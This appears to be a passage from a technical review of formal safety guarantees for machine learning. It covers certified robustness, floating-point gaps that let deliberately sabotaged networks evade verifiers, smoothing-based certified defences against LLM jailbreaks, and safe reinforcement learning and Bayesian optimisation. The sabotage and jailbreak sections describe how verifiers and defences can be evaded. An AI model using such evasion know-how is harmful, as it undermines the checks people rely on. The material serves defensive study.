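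Verifiers can handle other sets if someone describes them mathematically. One competition benchmark uses a generative network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and α,β-CROWN proved 64 of its 72 properties and refuted the other 8. These proofs cover the slants that the network can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting. On another benchmark, which concerns camera movements in a room, the tool proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

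Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the more basic objection that a certificate gives a distance within which the answer does not change, but the answer may already be wrong. If an attacker has moved an X-ray well into the region that the classifier labels "no finding", the altered image can have a large certified radius. A certificate is therefore not evidence that an image is free of tampering. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, and they recommend showing them only to trusted users.

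### The network on paper and the network in use

Most proofs assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. Calculated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision, the usual 32-bit format, and 1 in double precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid such a sum in a network that reads handwritten digits and made the network work normally or fail depending on the result. One version was right on 98.1% of test images in double precision and 0.1% in single precision. All eight verifiers they tested missed the sabotage when the network ran in a different precision from the verifier.

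The order of additions also matters, and that order can depend on the hardware or on how many images the computer processes at once. On a graphics processor, a similar network had 98.1% accuracy when it processed ten images at a time and 0.1% when it processed one at a time, although the verifiers did catch that version.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, a risk that matters most to a hospital buying a classifier from a supplier it does not fully trust. Rounding can also invalidate certificates for ordinary networks. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

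Careful calculation can correct many of these errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) accounts for rounding in both the network and the certifier, and reports little loss of certified accuracy on every model tested except the one for CIFAR-10. To get a proof that applies to the deployed classifier, the hospital would have to fix the classifier's precision and order of operations and give the verifier the same settings.

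### Language models

A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a verifier cannot pass a range of values through the model as it can with pixel brightness. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would in the worst case have to try them all. To prove something about all prompts, a verifier needs a set with enough structure to reason about without listing its members.

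Existing proofs cover much less. The sentence filter in the competition table is a network with 128 hidden neurons that classifies lists of 30 numbers. The proof does not cover the separate language model that turns sentences into those lists. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Attention is the operation that determines how much each token draws on the others. The tests used five text samples, and the bounds apply to the behaviour of those layers, not to the text the model generates.

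Smoothing scales better because it needs only the model's answers. In place of Gaussian noise, a developer can delete random parts of the prompt and take a vote on whether to refuse. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 10 at random, and an attacker has replaced 5. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

(95 choose 10) / (100 choose 10) ≈ 0.58

so the attack can affect at most 42% of the copies. If the model would refuse more than 92% of copies of the original prompt, a majority still refuses after the attack. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most six replaced tokens in this set-up, and an attacker can usually rewrite the whole request.

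Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this idea to Llama-3. They keep the fixed parts of the prompt intact, delete only from the rest, and train the model to handle the gaps. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% applies only to the attacks they tested, whereas the certificate covers any attack that changes no more than a limited number of tokens.

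SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in the prompt. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once some number of characters has changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because the success rate declines gradually. The paper replaces the assumption with a failure probability estimated from two known kinds of attack. This is more realistic, but the success rate of a new kind of attack may decline more slowly, in which case the certificate may not hold.

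### Do certificates end the cycle of broken defences?

Mangal and colleagues reply to the critics that certificates offer a way out of the contest between attackers and defenders. Accuracy under known attacks is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, which a better attack can lower, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit that no later attack within the stated set can reduce. Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers can use attacks outside this set, but regard resistance to tiny changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical models.

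Their reply holds if the hospital certifies each image as it arrives. Suppose an attacker has altered an X-ray by less than the radius r, and the hospital finds that the classifier gives the same diagnosis to every image within r of the altered one. The original also lies within that distance, so the hospital knows, without seeing it, that the classifier would have given it the same diagnosis. If the check fails, the classifier abstains and a radiologist reads the image, so the attacker can create extra work but cannot change a diagnosis. This protection does not cover changes larger than r.

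The binomial check also extends to attacks if a test image counts as a failure unless a verifier can show that the diagnosis is both right and constant within r. With at most 84 failures in 1,000 images, the hospital could state with 95% confidence that at most 10% of future patients from the same population would get a wrong diagnosis, even if someone altered every image by up to r. Current methods fall far short of this standard on harder images. The CIFAR-10 network certified for changes of 2/255 would have about 340 failures in 1,000.

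## Learning policies under safety constraints

Guarantees for predictors assume that the stream of cases is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the predictions. This is roughly true of an X-ray classifier, whose outputs have little effect on which patients arrive at the hospital. A policy, however, affects its own later inputs. If a program that controls an infusion pump speeds up a drug, it helps determine the patient's blood pressure an hour later, so a different program would then have had different inputs.

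For a finished policy, developers can avoid this difficulty by counting a whole run as one case. Suppose they freeze the pump's program, simulate 1,000 independent treatments and find an overdose in 84 of them. If future treatments resemble the simulated ones, the exact binomial check supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of treatments will include an overdose. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, likewise use sampled runs to bound the probability that a fixed policy breaks a safety rule. For a real patient or robot, the hardest assumption to justify is that the sampled runs represent deployment, though they call it trivial. Their method also estimates one safe region for a strict limit on violations and another for a looser limit, then trains the policy further on situations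 between the two. That training produces a new policy, so its bounds have to come from new runs.

Guarantees are harder to provide during learning because every update changes the policy, and data from the old policy no longer represent the new one. A hospital whose patients change has to estimate how much more common each kind of patient has become, but developers can calculate the likelihood ratio between the old and new policies. As Prinster and colleagues point out in *Conformal Policy Control*, the probability that each policy will choose an action is known, even though the action's outcome is not.

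### Limits on expected cost

Researchers usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost to the ordinary MDP, which already has a reward for each step. For the pump, the cost could be 1 for every minute in which the patient's blood pressure is unsafe. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form:

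maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ κ

The user chooses the limit κ, and both averages are over the runs that the policy itself produces.

*Lagrangian methods* turn the limit into a price. They train the policy to maximise

reward − λ · (cost − κ)

and adjust the price λ as they go. If the pump's patients average five unsafe minutes against a limit of two, λ rises and the next policies pay more for each unsafe minute. If the average falls below two, λ falls. The policy can exceed the limit for many updates before the price is high enough, so these methods offer little protection while training is under way.

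*Constrained policy optimisation*, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks the limit at every update. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that act much like the current policy and have an estimated cost within κ. The new policy must act like the current one because the current policy's data are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. In theory, the new policy's cost is at most the old policy's cost plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the two policies. In practice, the algorithm uses sampled estimates and approximations, either of which can cause it to exceed the limit. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), neither family of methods generally guarantees that the policy stays within the limit throughout training.

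Learning from recorded data avoids accidents during training. Su and colleagues keep only the recorded runs whose total cost is within the limit, κ, and train a model to imitate them given a target reward and the remaining cost budget. They relabel every run so that its budget starts at κ, which lets the model learn from runs well inside the limit as well as those close to it. The resulting policies met their cost limits in 35 of 38 test tasks. This is a good record, but it doesn't show whether the method would work on a new task.

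### From expected cost to the chance of any violation

A limit on expected cost can permit a violation in every run. Suppose that one pump program gives every patient one unsafe minute. A second gives 99% of patients none and the other 1% a hundred. Both have an expected cost of 1, but the probability of any violation is 100% for the first program and 1% for the second. A *chance constraint* limits this probability directly:

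P(any unsafe step during the run) ≤ α

With α = 1%, it accepts the second program and rejects the first, even though 100 minutes of unsafe blood pressure is much more dangerous for a patient than a single minute. Users who care about both the frequency and the severity of violations need both kinds of limit.

The *union bound* connects them. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

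P(any unsafe step) ≤ P(step 1 is unsafe) + … + P(step T is unsafe) = E[number of unsafe steps]

If a policy's expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, its chance of any violation is therefore at most 1%. Over 1,000 steps, this limit allows an average risk of one in 100,000 per step. A policy can exceed the limit and still meet the chance constraint, as the second pump program does with an expected number of unsafe steps 100 times the limit.

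Developers often accept the stricter test because it is easier to train on. A chance constraint produces one yes-or-no signal for a whole run, which makes it hard to tell which action caused a violation. Mestres and colleagues found that training on that signal tended to stall, so they used a cost for each step instead.

### Testing a new policy on old data

*High-confidence policy improvement*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds a test before deployment.

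1. Split the old policy's records into two parts.
2. Train a candidate policy on the first part.
3. Use the second part to estimate how well the candidate would have performed, and calculate a lower confidence bound.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is above a chosen floor, such as the old policy's performance. Otherwise keep the old policy.

Step 3 is called *off-policy evaluation*, because the records come from a different policy from the one under test. It gives each recorded run the weight

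w = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the action taken) / (old policy's probability of it)

Both policies act in the same world, so the probabilities of the world's responses cancel out in the weight. The average of weight times reward is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance.

Suppose the old pump program chooses the fast rate for 20% of patients and the standard rate for the rest, while the candidate chooses the fast rate for 60%. A patient who got the fast rate has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and any other patient has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If treatment succeeds for 80% of patients at the fast rate and 70% at the standard rate, the old program succeeds for 72% and the candidate would succeed for 76%. The table shows the 95% lower bounds when the estimate is exactly 76%.

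| Method for the lower bound | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 64.4% | 72.3% |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| t-test | 70.8% | 74.4% |

With 1,000 records, all three methods reject a candidate that really is better, and with 10,000 all three accept it. The first two are valid for any sample size, but the t-test assumes the average is roughly normally distributed, which can be badly wrong if a few records have very large weights. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes the measured variance into account. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) distinguishes two variants of the method by Thomas and colleagues, one with finite-sample confidence intervals and one with a t-test.

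*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) states the guarantee that the probability of returning a policy below the user's minimum acceptable performance is at most δ. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) stresses that a high performance estimate alone is not enough, because it may be high by chance.

The weights become a serious problem in long runs. In the pump example, each decision doubles the average squared weight, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 500 if each involves one decision, and about one if each involves ten. The variance is also high whenever the old policy rarely took an action that the new one often takes. The test therefore tends to reject any policy that differs much from the old one, however good it is.

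*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) starts from a learned model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its errors. In a simulated hill-climbing car task, this led to much larger policy improvements than plain importance weighting, which could not accept policies far from the original. The lower bound in that experiment was an estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, so it was approximate. *CoinDICE* (2020) notes that most earlier methods apply concentration inequalities or resampling to weighted estimates. It instead estimates the necessary corrections while solving an optimisation problem for the bounds.

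Past data can sometimes be used to test a new policy without reweighting. *InvEvolve* (2026) has a language model write rules for managing stock, replays them on past data and uses confidence intervals to choose among them. The replay is sound if the amount in stock doesn't affect how much customers order.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the adopt-or-keep rule at every update of a driving policy, with performance expected to rise each time. Without a correction for the number of tests, the chance of adopting a worse policy at some point grows with every update. The rule also compares a lower bound on the candidate's performance with a point estimate of the current policy's performance, so it can adopt a worse policy if that estimate is too low.

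### Conformal policy control

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. Prinster and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, instead look for a mixture of the old and new policies that is safe enough. Their *conformal policy control* needs a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π₁, which developers may have trained in any way. For each situation x and action a, it defines

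π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π₁(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) )

Here ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The new policy can favour an action more than the old policy does, but only up to a limit set by β. A small β gives the old policy, and a large β gives the new one.

In the pump example, suppose that 1% of patients on the standard rate and 10% of those on the fast rate have a dangerous drop in blood pressure. The hospital accepts a risk of 5%. The old program's risk is 2.8%, and the new program's would be 6.4%. With β = 1, the minimum is 0.4 for the standard rate and 0.2 for the fast rate, so after rescaling, a third of patients get the fast rate.

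To choose β, the method reweights the old program's records. The weight w_i is the probability of the recorded action under π_β divided by its probability under the policy that produced the record. A value of β passes if

(Σ w_i · L_i + w_max · B) / (Σ w_i + w_max) ≤ α

L_i is the loss in record i, B is the largest possible loss, and w_max is the largest weight the next patient could have. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the formula assumes the worst outcome for the next patient. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 records, with 8 drops among 800 patients on the standard rate and 20 among 200 on the fast rate:

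| β | Patients who get the fast rate | Left side of the formula | Passes at α = 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (old program) | 20% | 2.9% | Yes |
| 1 | 33% | 4.2% | Yes |
| 1.46 | 42% | 5.0% | Yes |
| 2 | 50% | 5.7% | No |
| 3 (new program) | 60% | 6.7% | No |

The search starts at the safe end and stops before the first failure, as does gCRC, the same researchers' rule for setting thresholds. Here it stops at a β of about 1.46. If the hospital had known the risks exactly, it could have raised β to 1.6 and given 44% of patients the fast rate.

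The program can sample actions without calculating all the rescaled probabilities. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β · π₀/π₁, or always if this exceeds 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 1.46, it accepts every standard rate and 49% of fast rates. This method is useful for language models, which have too many possible outputs to list, but rejected outputs use computing time.

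The guarantee is

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the expected loss is at most about 6%. The guarantee for gCRC requires the loss itself to change smoothly with the threshold, a property of the outside world that developers can't enforce. Here only the policy has to change smoothly with β, and the clipping rule ensures that it does. The theorem does not supply a value for ε, however, so users have to establish how stable the choice of β is in their own application.

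The other assumptions are plausible only for some systems. The old policy's true risk must be at most α. Developers must be able to compute the probability of an action under each policy, and no policy may give zero probability to an action that another one takes. The situations must keep coming from the same distribution. This last assumption is plausible for a language model that answers separate questions, if the whole answer counts as one action, but not for a pump that makes a new decision every minute, because each dose affects the next situation.

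The guarantee also requires exact weights. After several rounds of updates, these involve a sum over every possible order of the past data, which takes too long to compute. The experiments instead treat past actions as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies, and estimate w_max from a sample. The theorem does not cover these approximations, so the results are only empirical.

In one experiment, a program chose which records a model should learn from next, using data on robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending. The researchers marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible, and the program tended to choose them because the model was least certain about them. Conformal policy control kept the share of infeasible choices at the 20% target while the model's error fell. On some datasets, the final error was lower than without any control.

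Another experiment imitated protein design. A small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols, and a string was infeasible if it contained certain neighbouring pairs. Over 20 rounds of training for higher scores, the share of infeasible strings quickly rose above 80% without control. With control, the researchers could set this share through α while scores still improved. Values of α above 0.6 gave slightly better scores than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% failure rate may be acceptable here because an infeasible string only wastes an evaluation. That rate would be unacceptable for a hospital drug pump, and tighter limits leave less room to explore.

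A third test added conformal policy control to a standard optimiser on an artificial two-dimensional problem. Without it, the optimiser broke the constraint more often than the 40% target at all three settings of its randomness. With it, the optimiser stayed well below the target and scored about as well or better.

Prinster and colleagues contrast their method with that of Thomas and colleagues, which either certifies a policy as safe with high probability or returns none. The newer method can make an unsafe policy usable by restricting it, but its risk limit holds only on average over calibration samples.

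### A humanoid robot and a drone

Neither method is well suited to a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, since the weights would multiply over hundreds of steps. Mestres and colleagues use an approach that collects new simulated runs, or *rollouts*, at every update. An ordinary learning algorithm called PPO proposes a change to the policy's parameters. The method then takes the nearest change ξ that satisfies

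a · V + g · ξ + (b/2) · |ξ|² ≤ 0

V is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, so it is negative for a safe policy. The gradient g gives the effect of each parameter on that cost, and a and b are positive settings. The rule allows large changes in any direction when the expected cost is far below its limit, but only changes that are expected to lower the cost when it is at the limit.

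The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly past obstacles. For example, the squatting robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground, and the drone had to stay 0.1 metres clear of obstacles and the edge of its arena. In simulation, their policies broke the rules much less often than ordinary PPO, usually with similar rewards. On the squatting task, they were safer than constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian version of PPO. PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well when the penalty was right, but the right penalty varied from task to task.

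The trained policies also worked on the real machines without further training. The study gives no violation rate for these hardware demonstrations, so the evidence about how often violations occur comes from simulation.

### 350 million rollouts

The method has a theorem, but Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some of its conditions. The most demanding condition concerns the number of rollouts, N, at each update. For a policy with d parameters, the theorem requires

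N ≥ max( 2B² · ln(4/δ) / ε², 2d · G² · ln(4d/δ) / ε² )

Here ε is the sampling error allowed in the estimates, δ is the failure probability for one update, and B and G bound a single rollout's estimate of the cost and of each entry of its gradient. Take 100,000 parameters, which is roughly the size of the networks in the study, with ε = 0.1, B = G = 1 and δ = 0.01. The first term is about 1,200. The second is

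2 · 100,000 · ln(40,000,000) / 0.01 ≈ 350 million

Measuring the cost therefore takes far less computation than measuring how each of 100,000 parameters affects it. At 500 steps per rollout, one update based on measuring all these effects would need 175 billion simulated steps, more than 200 times as many as the study used to train any of its policies. The study ran 2,048 to 8,192 simulations in parallel and advanced each by only 24 or 32 steps per update.

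The failure probability also adds up over updates. At δ = 0.01, the union bound gives no guarantee after 100 updates, and the study's training runs had thousands. This is easy to fix because the required number of rollouts depends on δ only through a logarithm. Spreading a total failure probability of 1% over 6,000 updates would raise that number to about 520 million.

Even then, the theorem would not guarantee that the cost stays within its limit. If the estimates have no bias, the excess it allows is at least ε + ε²/(2ab). With ε = 0.1, this minimum is 0.15 for the drone's settings and more than 250 for the humanoid's, although the cost can't exceed 1 in this example. Real estimates are also biased, and Mestres and colleagues have no tight bounds on that bias.

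There is also a gap between the expected cost and the probability of a violation. The union bound requires every step to count equally, but the researchers discounted each successive step by a further 1% because this improved training. In a ten-second humanoid episode of 500 steps, a violation at the end then counts for less than 1% of one at the start. Their theorem accounts for this by multiplying the target probability by a factor that is about 30 for such an episode. With a target of 10%, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of a violation is at most 3, which is true of any probability.

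Mestres and colleagues say that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, so these calculations do not show that the robots are unsafe. The policies finished training in simulation, where a fall harms nobody, before they ran on the hardware, so the simplest guarantee comes from testing whole runs. If the real drone completed 59 independent ten-second flights (about ten minutes in total) without a violation, its developers could state with 95% confidence that at most 5% of flights under the same conditions would include a violation.

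## Safe exploration with Gaussian process confidence bounds

The humanoid robot and the drone learned in simulation. If no simulator is accurate enough, a system has to learn on the real machine or patient, and every trial has to be safe, including the first. *Safe exploration* methods start from a few settings that engineers know are safe and use a probabilistic model to estimate how far from those settings the system can safely move.

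The best-studied methods for safe exploration are forms of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model, such as a Gaussian process, to choose each experiment and find good settings in few trials. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on real hardware, the earliest from 2007. Most safe versions build on SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Researchers have since applied SafeOpt and its variants to controllers, robots and deep brain stimulation.

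### Three measurements and a prediction

Suppose engineers are adjusting one setting of an infusion pump. Each test gives a score for how well the pump holds a patient's blood pressure, and a score below 0 is unsafe. Settings 1, 2 and 3 have scored 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The engineers want to know whether they can safely try 3.5.

A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Before any test, it gives the score at each setting a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A *kernel* states how strongly the scores at two settings are correlated. A common choice is

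k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

where ℓ is the length scale. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 for settings one unit apart and 0.14 for settings two units apart. GP regression updates this distribution with the measurements, and the new mean and variance at setting x are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

K is the table of correlations between the tested settings, k(x) lists their correlations with x, y lists the measured scores, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the variance of the measurement noise, here 0.01. For the three tests, the mean works out as

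μ(x) = 0.18 · k(x, 1) + 0.16 · k(x, 2) + 0.87 · k(x, 3)

| Setting | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | μ − 2σ | μ − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.06 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.73 | −0.91 | −1.63 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 | −2.99 |

Far from the tests, the model returns to its starting assumption of 0 ± 1. The formula for σ does not contain the scores, so wildly varying scores would not widen the band unless someone changed the kernel or noise level.

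### The SafeOpt loop

1. Start from settings known to be safe.
2. Fit the GP to all measurements so far and compute the lower bound μ − βσ and the upper bound μ + βσ for every setting.
3. Count a setting as safe if its lower bound is at or above the limit.
4. Among the safe settings, find those that could still be the best and those whose test could show that further settings are safe. Test the most uncertain of these.
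5. Add the result to the data and repeat.

With β = 2, the pump is allowed to run at 3.5 but not at 4. A good score at 3.5 would raise the lower bound at 4. With β = 3, the pump is not allowed to run at 3.5 either.

Sui's original version also uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a cap on how fast the score can change per unit of the setting. A new setting counts as safe if the lower bound at some known safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two settings, is at or above the safety limit. At setting 3, the lower bound with β = 2 is 0.79, so L = 1 would allow settings up to 3.79.

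### The theorem and the size of β

SafeOpt's safety theorem says that

P( f(x_t) ≥ h for every trial t ) ≥ 1 − δ

where f is the true score function, x_t is the setting in trial t and h is the safety limit. The probability is over the measurement noise, and f is fixed but unknown. The proof needs a band that contains f at every setting and after every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the band does contain f, any setting whose lower bound clears the limit really is safe. A Bayesian credible interval is not enough, because it covers one setting at one time and assumes that nature drew f from the prior.

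The theorem assumes that the starting settings are safe, that the noise has a known size, that L is correct, and that f belongs to the kernel's function space with a norm of at most a known number B. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend computing β with a formula based on Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

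R measures the size of the noise. For the three pump tests, with R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the second term of β is 4.7. With B = 2 added, the lower bound at setting 3 falls to 0.33, so with L = 1, only settings up to 3.33 are allowed.

### The bound on the norm

The kernel's function space, which mathematicians call a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, contains the functions one can build by adding up bumps of the kernel's shape, along with the limits of such sums. If f is the sum of bumps a_i · k(x, x_i), its norm is

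‖f‖ = √( Σ_i Σ_j a_i · a_j · k(x_i, x_j) )

A single bump of height 2 has a norm of 2. A steep drop has a much higher norm because it takes large bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel. With ℓ = 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over two units of the setting has a norm of at least 1.5. If it falls that far over half a unit, the norm is at least 4.1, and over a tenth of a unit, at least 20. When the engineers choose B, they therefore assume a limit on how abruptly the score can fall between or beyond their tests.

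They may know from pharmacology how fast blood pressure can respond to a drug, but this limits the curve's slope, not its norm. The norm depends on the kernel and on the whole curve, including its values at dangerous settings that nobody will ever test. If ℓ were 0.5 instead of 1, the minimum norm for the fall over half a unit would be 2.3 instead of 4.1 for the same pump.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. One expression represents the norm as a kind of energy in which rapid oscillations count heavily. This helps intuition, but calculating the norm this way requires knowing f. Other expressions use exact values of f and approach the norm from below as more values are included, so they cannot provide an upper bound.

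### What happens with β = 2

According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The theorem does not cover these versions. To see whether this matters in practice, they first tested whether the band with β = 2 contains the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements from each. On average per function, the true function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

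The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the value of about 4,450 expected if each function either always or never left the band. Whether the band fails therefore depends mostly on the function and much less on the noise. The test was also demanding because the measurements came from only a quarter of the range over which the band had to hold.

A function can leave the band without causing an accident, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10, with 20 trials per run. The last column of the table gives the score of the setting that looked best at the end, on a scale from the safety limit (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

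| Method | Could not start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

On most functions, β = 2 did little harm, which fits the good results that many robotics groups report. But an engineer has one function and doesn't know whether it resembles the worst of the hundred. With δ = 0.01, the theorem's guarantee of at most 1% applies to each function separately, so an average can mislead. In the row for B = 2.5, the average was 0.86%, but one function had 13.4%.

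With the correct norm bound, no run was unsafe, but nearly a third could not start. Doubling the bound as a precaution stopped two thirds of the runs. A correct norm bound is not enough to ensure safety, because violations returned when the researchers gave the algorithm a length scale four times too large.

### Safety from slopes and noise limits

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), takes the GP out of the safety decision. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the measurement error never exceeds. After measuring a score y at setting x, it counts another setting x′ as safe if

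y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If both limits are correct, every trial is certain to be safe. In the pump example, the score of 1.0 at setting 3, with E = 0.2 and L = 1, allows settings up to 3.8. The GP only chooses which safe setting to test next, so engineers can adjust β without affecting this guarantee.

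In the experiments, LoSBO was always safe and found better settings than SafeOpt, but the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which a real user could not do. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest obtaining L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating it from trials on the machine is circular, since those trials would already have to be safe. LoSBO also requires a limit E on the noise, which normally distributed noise does not have. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore far enough to find a good setting.

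Even so, an engineer can argue about L and E. A pharmacologist could dispute the claim that raising the pump's setting by one unit never lowers the score by more than 1, but could not do the same for the claim that the norm is at most 10.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) keep the norm but estimate it in *PACSBO*. Their method generates many random functions that pass close to the measurements, then takes the average of their norms plus a margin for sampling error. A neural network trained on artificial examples gives a second estimate, which can only raise the result. In one example with a true norm of 1, the bound from the random functions fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. On a real rotating pendulum, the algorithm tried 15 settings without a failure.

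The norm estimate is valid only if the average norm of the random functions is at least as high as the norm of the true function. This condition can fail if the true function drops sharply between a few widely spaced measurements and the generator rarely produces such drops. The paper proves that the estimate is high enough with a chosen probability, but it does not give a safety theorem for the whole algorithm.

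Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) provide that theorem in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. They generate 1,000 random functions, sort them by norm, discard some of the largest and use the largest that remains. A binomial calculation limits how many they may discard, to about 78 in their setup. They also estimate separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, which helps because the steepest changes often lie in unsafe regions. For example, a controller with a gain of 0.9999 may be stable, while one with a gain of 1.0001 diverges exponentially.

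With their settings, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that all trials are safe with probability at least 0.9 · 0.99 ≈ 89%. A hospital is unlikely to accept a risk of up to 11% that at least one trial is unsafe, and lowering this risk means discarding fewer random functions, which raises the norm bound and slows exploration. The theorem also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect puts a prior on the function, so the guarantee is once again Bayesian.

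In a check on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. But the researchers built these functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the check provides little evidence about real-world functions. The new algorithm also tuned the pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment, but a single run is weak evidence for the theorem.

### Learning how the whole system behaves

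SafeOpt becomes impractical with more than about three settings, because it has to check a grid of all their combinations. A robot policy has far more parameters than that. The alternative is to learn the *dynamics*, the function that gives the next state from the current state and action, and use this model to predict whether a policy will be safe.

A policy is safe here if its expected cost stays within a limit, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Ideally, the policy would be safe under every dynamics model that fits the data, but it is impossible to check infinitely many models. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a finite number M of random models from a GP and requires the policy to stay below the limit, with some margin, in all of them. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the real system, the policy is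 safe there too.

To make such a close match likely, with probability at least 1 − δ, the theory requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp(−d · (B²/2 + φ)) )

Here d is the number of state variables, and B is now a known bound on a norm of the error in the initial model of the dynamics. The term φ grows as the required match gets closer. Even with φ = 0, its lowest possible value, a system with two state variables needs 11 samples at δ = 0.01 for B = 1, about 250 for B = 2, 37,000 for B = 3 and 330 billion for B = 5.

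In reality φ is far from 0, because small errors in the model add up over a run. For example, with runs of 100 steps, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a safety margin of 1, one sampled model would have to match the true dynamics to within 0.000007 everywhere.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples, the number in an earlier algorithm they compared against. By the same favourable calculation, that would be enough only for B up to 1.4. They describe the required number as a conservative worst case. The theorem also does not cover their main experiments, which drew a new random value at each step instead of following one consistent function.

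In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole on a cart, the method stayed within its cost limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. The samples clearly helped in these simulations, but the theorem does not explain why so few are enough.

### Handing over to a cautious policy

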